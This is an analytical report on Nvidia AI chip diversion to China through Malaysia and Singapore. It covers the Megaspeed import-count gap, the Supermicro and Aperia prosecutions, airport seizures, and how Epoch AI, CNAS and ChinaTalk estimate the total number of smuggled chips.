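An export record that lists an H100 and a buyer in Hong Kong is better evidence of diversion than a gap between two countries' totals, because it identifies the product and the companies. The record doesn't show whether the exporter had a US licence, but this matters little for most of the 50 shipments, since BIS applied a presumption of denial to such exports until January 2026. A few could have had an innocent purpose, such as returning a faulty board for repair. Checking them would require the underlying entries, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), published in July, cites the organisation's own data holdings.

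### Why $13.4 million is so far below the national totals

The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reports that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of GPUs to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025. That is almost 270 times the value of C4ADS's 50 shipments over three years. Part of the difference is that the $3.6 billion covers all GPU imports from Taiwan, including servers for Microsoft or Amazon, while C4ADS counted only chips that left Malaysia again for Hong Kong or China.

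But C4ADS's figure is also tiny compared with estimates of diversion. The $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records is about 240 times as large. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smugglers moved about 450,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025, more than a thousand times the number in the 50 shipments.

The search method explains much of this, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. An exporter can truthfully describe an H100 machine as a "server", and a search for model names will miss it. Such a search would also have missed the 72 servers that Malaysian customs stopped in June 2026, which were declared as computer components. That shipment alone was worth almost as much as all 50 shipments that C4ADS counted.

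Gaps in coverage leave out more shipments. If nobody sells a country's trade records, routes through it don't appear, so the prominence of Vietnam, India and Malaysia may partly reflect which countries' records are available. Cargo that changes planes in a free zone may leave no ordinary export declaration, and chips diverted inside Malaysia leave no export declaration of any kind.

The traders who appear in the data are probably not typical either. Someone who writes "H100" on a form for Hong Kong isn't trying to deceive local customs. In Malaysia, naming the chip carried little local risk before July 2025, when the country began to require permits. A large smuggling operation has more to lose, and so more reason to use a vague description. The 50 shipments therefore probably come from smaller, more careless traders. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low, which seems right,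 but they can't be reliably scaled up because nobody knows what fraction of smugglers name the chip.

### Megaspeed's imports

Records that name the importer also let an investigator add up everything one company has imported and then check whether the machines are still there. The best-known attempt concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore-registered cloud company whose import prices were used earlier to convert dollar values into chip counts. It rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba.

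The import figures behind those prices, at least 136,000 GPUs and $4.6 billion, come from a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation. Thairath Online's summary says that Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and that more than half of the chips were Blackwell-generation. The $4.6 billion equals a fifth of the value of all the computer hardware that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

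Most of the public detail concerns Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, which reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025 (Chuah, 2026, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*). If those shipments carried most of the $4.6 billion, they averaged around $20 million each, about 75 times the average in C4ADS's sample.

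Other totals for Megaspeed differ. The New York Times put the purchases it examined at about $2 billion. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. The totals cover different periods and presumably different records. Even when records name the company, an import total depends on which declarations the investigator obtained.

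Size alone did not make any of these imports illegal. Megaspeed faces two independent suspicions: that it sent chips on to China, and that it had a Chinese parent. If it did have a Chinese parent, exporters needed a licence to supply it, and unlicensed sales could have been unlawful even if every chip stayed in Johor.

The evidence on ownership is mixed. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton's office (2025) described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, which it called a Chinese government-owned cloud company. C4ADS found a network of beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Nvidia told the New York Times that a company outside China wholly owned and ran Megaspeed, and that there were no shareholders in China. Former US officials told the newspaper that Megaspeed's Chinese links should have ruled out sales of restricted hardware. Personal or business ties to China would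 not by themselves meet the legal test, which depends on where the headquarters and parent company are located.

### 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 catalogued

Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's sites and, according to the Bloomberg report, as quoted by Epoch AI, catalogued Megaspeed-owned "servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". That leaves about 50,000 chips from the import records without a known location.

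| | Chips | Value at the average import price | Power needed at 1.5 to 2 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import records | 136,000 | $4.6 billion | 204–272 MW |
| Nvidia's site checks | 86,000 | $2.9 billion | 129–172 MW |
| Difference | 50,000 | $1.7 billion | 75–100 MW |

Epoch AI assumes that four-fifths of the missing chips were B200s, which would make the missing chips equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. That is more than a third of the computing power in its list of alleged smuggling cases. But the difference between the two counts does not by itself show that any chips left Malaysia, and Epoch AI allows in its model for the possibility that none were diverted.

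Some of the difference may come from machines that arrived after Nvidia's inspections, since Bloomberg's import total runs to November 2025. To explain all of it, more than a third of Megaspeed's imports would have had to arrive after the count, which is unlikely given the known dates. The reported shipments to Speedmatrix ended in June 2025, the month in which Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. In a statement of 23 December 2025, Megaspeed said that Nvidia and others had carried out inspections in the preceding six months, so these took place in late June or later. Servers already on order could still have arrived after that, especially from other suppliers, and Nvidia may have included counts from earlier visits. Comparing the dates on the individual declarations with the dates of Nvidia's visits could settle the point.

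A few warehouses could hold 50,000 chips, which would fill about 6,250 eight-chip servers or 700 large racks. Finished data halls were scarce in Malaysia in the spring of 2025, and some buyers probably had to wait for space. If all 136,000 of Megaspeed's chips had been running in Malaysia that September, they would have used between 29 and 38 per cent of the electricity drawn by data centres on the peninsula's grid. That is a large share for one tenant, so some of the chips were quite likely idle or in another country.

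At the depreciation rates used earlier, leaving $1.7 billion of servers idle costs between $290 million and $560 million a year, so storage becomes a less plausible explanation as time passes. An owner could also show inspectors servers in a warehouse much more easily than it could explain missing ones, although a company under criminal investigation may have legal reasons to say little in public.

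Some of the 50,000 missing chips may be at sites that Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI describes a shortfall in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres, but the import total also includes shipments to Indonesia, and Nvidia may have left out the sites there. Megaspeed also has a company in Thailand, and a count in Malaysia would miss any machines moved there. This seems the most promising innocent explanation because it does not require a long delay, but it depends on which sites Nvidia visited.

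Adding the two countries' import records could also have counted some servers twice. If Speedmatrix imported a server into Malaysia and Megaspeed later moved it to Indonesia, both customs services would have recorded an import. Replacements for faulty machines would inflate the total too, though probably by only a few per cent.

Both numbers involve converting machines into chips, which could introduce errors. A rack of 72 GPUs may appear on a customs form as one unit or as 18 trays, and Nvidia catalogued servers and racks, not individual processors. An analyst who counted both a rack and its trays would count its chips twice. This mistake would have to affect about 700 racks to explain the difference, which could happen if one wrong rule were applied to every entry.

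The site checks counted only machines that Megaspeed owned, so a lawful sale to another company in Malaysia would reduce the count without any server being moved. Without a licence, selling the machines to a Chinese company's local subsidiary or shipping them to China would be diversion. Import records and a site count aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Sales contracts and Malaysia's export declarations could be, if the declarations were truthful.

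The amount of power Megaspeed rented is another check on how many chips it could run. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, ended Megaspeed's contract at its Malaysian site and gave the 68.4 megawatts to another cloud company, Zenplayer. That much power could run between 34,000 and 46,000 chips, up to about half of those Nvidia catalogued. Megaspeed must have used other sites for the rest. If the contracts for all its sites came to much less than 200 megawatts, it never had enough power to run everything it imported, which would raise the question of why it bought so much.

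### The replies of Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed has consistently denied wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit chip transfers or other illegal activity. The Malaysian ministry later contradicted part of this. It described its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant as routine monitoring and called any suggestion that it had cleared a company "inaccurate" (Tan 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). BIS did carry out a check in June 2025, but US authorities followed it with a criminal investigation.

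Nvidia responded that its own checks had found no sign of diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* reports this response alongside the New York Times' findings that Megaspeed had once planned to buy another $3.2 billion of Nvidia systems and stopped buying in July 2025. Nvidia's statement can be true even if 50,000 chips are missing, because inspectors can find 86,000 chips where they should be without learning anything about the chips they did not see.

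Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, months before it gave this assurance. Giving up a customer worth billions suggests that Nvidia took the risk more seriously than its public statements implied, although a supplier might do this as a precaution during an investigation, without believing the customer guilty.

### The American investigation

According to a joint account that the Departments of Justice and Commerce published on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for possible chip diversion. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS agents carried out an on-site check with Singaporean officials and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The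 Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Press accounts of the handover are less flattering. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), the New York Times cited unnamed officials who said Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025, reportedly telling them he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, writes that the inquiry stalled. Commerce replied that it had acted "strictly by the book". The stated purpose of the joint statement was to correct inaccurate reports, but Evertiq pointed out that it did not identify them. The transfer alone is weak evidence of interference, because prosecutors may well have asked to take over a serious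 case, as the Times reported.

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its list of companies that need a licence for American goods and technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) names Speedmatrix among them, along with companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The licence requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, including spare parts, and BIS will refuse applications by default. The rule also lists "7Road International" as an alias of the Singaporean and Thai Megaspeed companies. The alias supports the reported connection with 7Road but does not establish who owns Megaspeed now.

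BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. It can list a company because of such a risk, and the rule contains no finding that any diversion took place. As of 1 December, no charges against Megaspeed were public.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's police and customs started an investigation in February 2025 without a request from another country. The investigation concerned possible false declarations in server purchases by several companies, including Megaspeed, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The offence under Singaporean law would be deceiving a supplier, since Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls.

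The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singaporean market. Police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the buyers had declared. To find out, police needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up. Singapore said it had learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS check, although the US inquiry was by then at least six months old.

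The ministry also complained that the American server maker Supermicro had given limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US authorities since July 2025 had produced little. Epoch AI notes that press reports identify Nvidia and the server maker Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers. The Supermicro records may therefore be more relevant to the other companies under investigation.

In February 2026 the Singaporean police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in the company and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still open in November 2026. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that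 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it would continue.

Malaysia's position changed within days. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix and had received no evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. On 13 November his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether chips that Speedmatrix had imported had since left the country, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication the chips had left, and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request.

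The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, then disclosed that since April 2025 police had been looking into American claims that Malaysia was a transit point. AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026) reports that he did not say whether they had found supporting evidence. His remarks are compatible with Johari's if the police inquiry covered Malaysia as a whole, not Speedmatrix in particular. But if the authorities had not yet compared Speedmatrix's imports with its exports, the prime minister's statement is little evidence of where the chips were.

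### The announced inventory

On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs. The company said it took its export control obligations "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with the US authorities.

To resolve the case, the auditors would need to do more than produce a new total. They would need to match the serial numbers on suppliers' invoices with the machines they find, and obtain contracts and shipping papers for any machines that Megaspeed has sold or moved. BIS could also use a list of serial numbers to check whether the same chips had turned up in China. Because Megaspeed is paying for the audit, the result will be more credible if Nvidia or a government confirms it.

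The servers may also have moved since Nvidia catalogued them. Speedmatrix brought its own servers into the data centres it rented, so when Bridge ended the contract, the servers there had to go to another site, into storage or to a new owner. The auditors will have to trace those servers as well as the 50,000 chips already unaccounted for.

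## Seizures, prosecutions and estimates of the total diverted

Criminal investigators can trace a server further than shipment records allow, because they can obtain private messages, search warehouses and question the people involved. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with diverting servers to China through Southeast Asia. The servers were made by the American company Supermicro, and the indictment was the largest of its kind up to then.

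### The Supermicro case

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out allegations against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors say an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. They say many of the servers went from an American factory to Supermicro's site in Taiwan, then to the buyer in Southeast Asia, and then to China, and that nobody involved had a licence to send them to China.

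The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought. Prosecutors give a figure for deliveries to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there. They also allege that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China, because the buyer had no room to store or use so many. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips with the computing power of 141,000 H100s. At the same ratio, $510 million would be about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents.

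According to the indictment, the group used false paperwork and fake servers to mislead Supermicro's auditors and US government inspectors. If so, counting the machines in a building is good evidence that the chips are there only when inspectors also test the machines. The same caution applies to the site checks at Megaspeed.

A court filing of 9 October 2026 showed that Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate US export controls (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). His plea is much stronger evidence of the scheme than an accusation, but it does not establish how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive.

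On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao, who is also a fugitive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the diversion as partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Shao allegedly financed server purchases for them and coordinated shipment to China. Reuters, in a story The Straits Times published as *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), called this the most direct link so far between Megaspeed and illegal diversion. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told Congress he had seen no evidence of such diversion.

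Prosecutors have charged neither Supermicro nor Megaspeed. Supermicro blamed "three rogue individuals" for bypassing its compliance process and said it had blocked Megaspeed as a customer since February 2025. Megaspeed did not immediately comment on the new indictment, but had said in November that its business was lawful. If Supermicro's date is right, any servers that reached Megaspeed's customers in spring 2025 must have come through another buyer or from earlier purchases.

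Smaller American cases also involve Southeast Asia. In August 2025 the United States charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from California to China through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore, The Straits Times reported. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), a notice from a Maryland state intelligence centre, describes three defendants who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company to ship through Thailand.

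### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore's prosecutors use fraud law instead of export controls, and have charged people with lying to server makers. The Ministry of Home Affairs says the policy is not to condone companies that use their association with Singapore to evade foreign controls through fraud.

The main case concerns the Aperia group, a set of Singaporean technology companies. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that its chief executive, finance chief and head of sales allegedly conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to deceive Dell, Supermicro and Asus by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that the company Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. Three of the four first faced charges in February 2025. By July 2026 prosecutors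 had also charged four companies, and police had seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a house worth S$55 million (about $43 million).

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and also charged two companies in which he held senior posts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. According to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), the transactions ran from May 2024 to February 2025, the month the investigation began.

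If each of the 917 servers held eight chips, they held about 7,300 in total. At $250,000 each, the price of an H100 machine, the servers would be worth about $230 million. A few months before the November charge, Epoch AI had listed Aperia with about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, which is fairly close to these estimates. However, the authorities say only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips.

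The charges concern what the defendants told suppliers, and who bought the servers next. A court could therefore convict every defendant without deciding whether any chips reached China. Police traced some of the servers from Singapore to Malaysia, but the government has not publicly said where they ended up. All the charges were still allegations in November 2026.

### The servers stopped at Kuala Lumpur's airport

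Malaysian customs found 72 servers worth RM52.9 million (about $12.9 million) at the airport on 5 June 2026. On 15 October, officers found another 30, worth $12.2 million, in the same free trade zone. Neither shipment had the required permit, and officials declined to name the Asian country each was bound for.

The values suggest that the two shipments held different generations of hardware. The June servers were worth about $180,000 each, close to the $190,000 that large buyers reportedly paid for an eight-chip H100 machine in 2025. The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, roughly the price of a machine with eight B200s. If so, the June shipment held 576 H100s and the October shipment held 240 B200s, equivalent to 600 H100s, so the computing power stayed about the same although the number of servers fell by more than half. The models are a guess, because customs may have estimated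 the values only roughly.

Fortune reported that customs linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five attempts, including the one in June. Officers called in the Malaysian companies that had handled the two shipments to help with the investigation, and announced no charges at the time. The seized servers never left the airport, so they do not add to the number of chips in China.

### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

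Serial numbers can link a machine in China to a particular sale abroad. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a system made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, was installed in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed. Gigabyte then matched the reported serial numbers to a system it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

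Gigabyte said it did not know how the system had got to China and would stop supplying the customer if it found a breach of their agreement. It did not name the customer but believed it had made further, smaller shipments to the same buyer. Gigabyte requires its customers to promise in writing not to divert servers and tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. It declined to comment on whether Megaspeed was a customer. TechSpot also cites shipping records that list a Gigabyte unit among the suppliers of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Huang left in August 2025.

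The match is better evidence of the route than a trade statistic because it identifies the same machine at both ends. A physical inspection would be more conclusive, because Bloomberg took the serial numbers from Chinese documents. Companies linked to Huang had used up to $270 million of AI equipment as security for loans, and much of it was registered at the same site. A borrower has a reason to list equipment that is somewhere else, but one inventing assets would be unlikely to produce the serial numbers of a real Gigabyte system by chance.

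The system is equivalent to about 180 H100s and would have cost roughly $3 million. It was shipped after Malaysia's permit rule took effect, so sending it on from Malaysia would have required a permit. Gigabyte said that neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

| Case | Hardware | Status in December 2026 | Evidence of arrival in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro (US) | $2.5 billion of servers bought | One guilty plea; one defendant awaiting trial; two fugitives | Prosecutors allege at least $510 million |
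| Aperia and others (Singapore) | 917 servers in the latest charges | Five people and six companies charged | None made public |
| Airport seizure, June 2026 (Malaysia) | 72 servers, $12.9 million | Seized; under investigation | None; stopped in transit |
| Airport seizure, October 2026 (Malaysia) | 30 servers, $12.2 million | Seized; under investigation | None; stopped in transit |
| Gigabyte system | 72 chips | No public charges | Serial numbers in Chinese documents |

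### Why cases do not show how much a route carries

Together these cases leave little doubt that traders have moved restricted chips to China through Southeast Asia. They can't show how many chips, because nobody knows what fraction of the shipments investigators catch.

Any total estimated from the Malaysian seizures depends on how customs chose which consignments to open, which it has not disclosed. If officers at the airport opened one in fifty suspicious consignments at random, the 102 servers they found would suggest that about 5,100 had passed through. If they acted on a tip about one syndicate, the 102 might be almost everything that moved through the airport in those months.

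Chance also affects which cases become public. Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, and the Gigabyte system came to light because documents that reporters obtained listed its serial numbers. Cases can also take a long time to become public. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the US government's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the unnamed buyer and the publication of the indictment. A growing number of prosecutions in 2026 may therefore reflect smuggling in 2024 and 2025, more investigators, or both.

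The cases also vary in size. The alleged Supermicro purchases are worth about 200 times as much as either airport seizure. If prosecutors had not found that scheme, the known total would be about half as large, although the number of chips in China would be the same.

### Epoch AI's list of alleged cases

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate the total from known cases. The estimate covers chips physically smuggled into China up to the end of 2025 and excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. One half of the estimate starts from chips that went missing outside China, and the other starts from sellers inside China. In principle, both should give the same total, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user.

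The first half starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. It excludes attempts known to have failed, so seizures like Malaysia's would not count.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed (chips not found at its sites) | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
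| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Three smaller cases | under 500 | under 150 |
| Total (Epoch AI's rounding) | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The quality of the evidence varies. In the Hao Global case, a plea deal supports the belief that the chips reached China, whereas "William" and "Mike" are just names that brokers gave to reporters. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power, so errors in the other rows have little effect on the total. Adding Aperia, Li Ming and ALX Solutions, the Californian company in the August 2025 case, brings the share with a Southeast Asian link to about 95 per cent. American and Singaporean investigators have concentrated on the region, so this figure may overstate its share of all smuggling.

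Epoch AI then reduces the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also discounts the total for inaccurate reporting, using a median accuracy of 80 per cent. Taking the middle of each range gives 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for everyone else. These add up to 191,000, which the 80 per cent accuracy figure reduces to about 153,000.

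### How the detection rate changes the total

The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

Total smuggled = alleged amount × share that is true and reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of diverted computing power that has been discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. It bases the estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Police probably catch a smaller share of the drug trade, but an investigator who identifies a chip smuggler can often reconstruct earlier deals from company records.

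| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 reached China | Total if 153,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 310,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Every row uses the same evidence, but the total in the first row is eight times that in the last. The total is also more sensitive to the rate when the rate is low. With the smaller figure, raising the rate from 10 to 25 per cent lowers the total by about 900,000 H100-equivalents, while raising it from 50 to 80 per cent lowers it by only about 115,000. The upper end of any such estimate therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks it is that investigators have missed nearly all the diverted chips.

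Epoch AI runs this calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. The median result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simple arithmetic in the right-hand column gives nearly the same interval.

A detection rate of 25 per cent is a reasonable guess, but measuring the rate would require knowing the total. Tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they normally miss by auditing a random sample of returns. No one has done the equivalent for AI servers, for instance by choosing import declarations at random and visiting every machine. The rate may be higher than 25 per cent, because the calculation uses the share of smuggled computing power detected, not the share of smugglers caught. A scheme worth billions leaves more traces than a student carrying six chips, so investigators could miss most smugglers and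 still find most of the chips.

The December 2026 indictment could raise or lower the estimate. Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer of the Supermicro servers as different companies with different suppliers. If the missing Megaspeed chips are among the Supermicro servers, the list counts them twice. Removing them from the discounted figure leaves about 109,000 H100-equivalents and lowers the total at a 25 per cent detection rate from 610,000 to about 440,000. If they are separate and all of them went to China, the total rises to about 790,000.

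### The estimate from China's resale market

The other half of the estimate starts from traders in China, where selling the chips is legal and sellers advertise. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and spoke to 11. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

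The calculation multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a vendor. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 vendors, each generally selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and thinks that roughly 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through them. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are 75 vendors and 1,565 chips each, which gives sales of 117,000 chips. Dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 143,000.

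For 2025, Epoch AI uses a wider range for the number of vendors, from 20 to 200, because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for larger vendors during the H20 ban from April to July. The Financial Times reported that one vendor, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of hardware in those months.

The sales volumes are the least reliable input. Dealers have a motive to exaggerate their stock to potential customers, and several shops may be offering the same servers from one wholesaler. But reporters are unlikely to find a company that quietly imports chips for its own use. The resale half of the estimate gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, with a 90 per cent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

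Epoch AI averages the results of the two halves, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is close to that of the resale half, even though that half has less weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values that raises the average.

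The combined interval is narrower than either original interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two estimates have different sources of error. They share some evidence. Zhou, William and Mike appear on both lists, and some of the hardware that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

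If the central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They made up more than half if the true figure is at the upper end of the interval. If it is at the lower end, most of the smuggling has already led to an indictment or an investigation.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates were lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from 20,000 to 800,000. In late 2023, CNAS had judged that the volume was still fairly low but would probably grow. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS figure to 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

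| Median estimates, from Epoch AI's comparison | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(Medians for single years do not add up exactly to the median for both.)

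Epoch AI's chip counts are 24 per cent higher than CNAS's for 2024 and 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's for 2025, but its figures for computing power are 54 per cent higher in both years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83 per cent were of the H100's generation, while CNAS assumed about 67 per cent, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwell chips, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report both support a large share of Blackwells.

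The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and sales volumes from CNAS, which is why the midpoints worked through above give 143,000 chips, almost the same as the CNAS estimate. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria also commented on Epoch AI's work before publication. If the newspapers counted some sellers twice in the summer of 2024, all three estimates are too high for the same reason. The main evidence that only Epoch AI used is the diversion cases, and estimating a total from them depends on the unknown detection rate.

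### Smuggled chips and the region's recorded imports

At $34,000 per chip, the average price of Megaspeed's imports, the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled would have cost about $16 billion. That is more than two-thirds of the roughly $23 billion of computer hardware that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. But much of the smuggling must have taken other routes, such as through Singapore, Thailand or Vietnam, or from the United States without passing through Southeast Asia.

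Malaysia's electricity use helps to set a limit on the total diverted. Its 2025 imports from Taiwan would have contained about 530,000 AI chips if they had all been AI servers. If all 280,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate for that year had come from these imports, the remaining 250,000 would need between 375 and 500 megawatts. The load of Malaysia's data centres rose by 566 megawatts between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, which would cover those chips but leave only 66 to 191 megawatts for all the growth in ordinary computing and for any older AI chips that came into use. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025, 110,000 chips, smugglers would have taken about a fifth of Malaysia's imports, too small a share to detect in the electricity figures.

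The gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records is much smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of the total diverted. The estimate may be too high, but the gap may also leave out diverted servers that were made outside Malaysia. Many of the servers in the Supermicro case came from American factories, so a truthful Chinese importer would not have declared them as Malaysian.

Even very large diversion would be hard to see in Southeast Asia's total imports. In the spring of 2025, $510 million of Supermicro servers allegedly went to China within about three weeks. If Taiwan recorded all of them as exports to Southeast Asia in April and May, they made up about 2.5 per cent of its exports to the region in those two months.

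## Chips that stay in place but serve Chinese companies

Import figures can't be used to detect remote access to chips. When a Chinese company rents servers in Johor over a network, the importer has told customs the truth, the machines are in the declared building, and they use about as much electricity as expected for their number. Only data cross the border, so the servers never appear in Malaysia's exports or China's imports. A smuggled server, by contrast, is no longer where its buyer said it would be, so an investigator with its serial number may be able to trace it.

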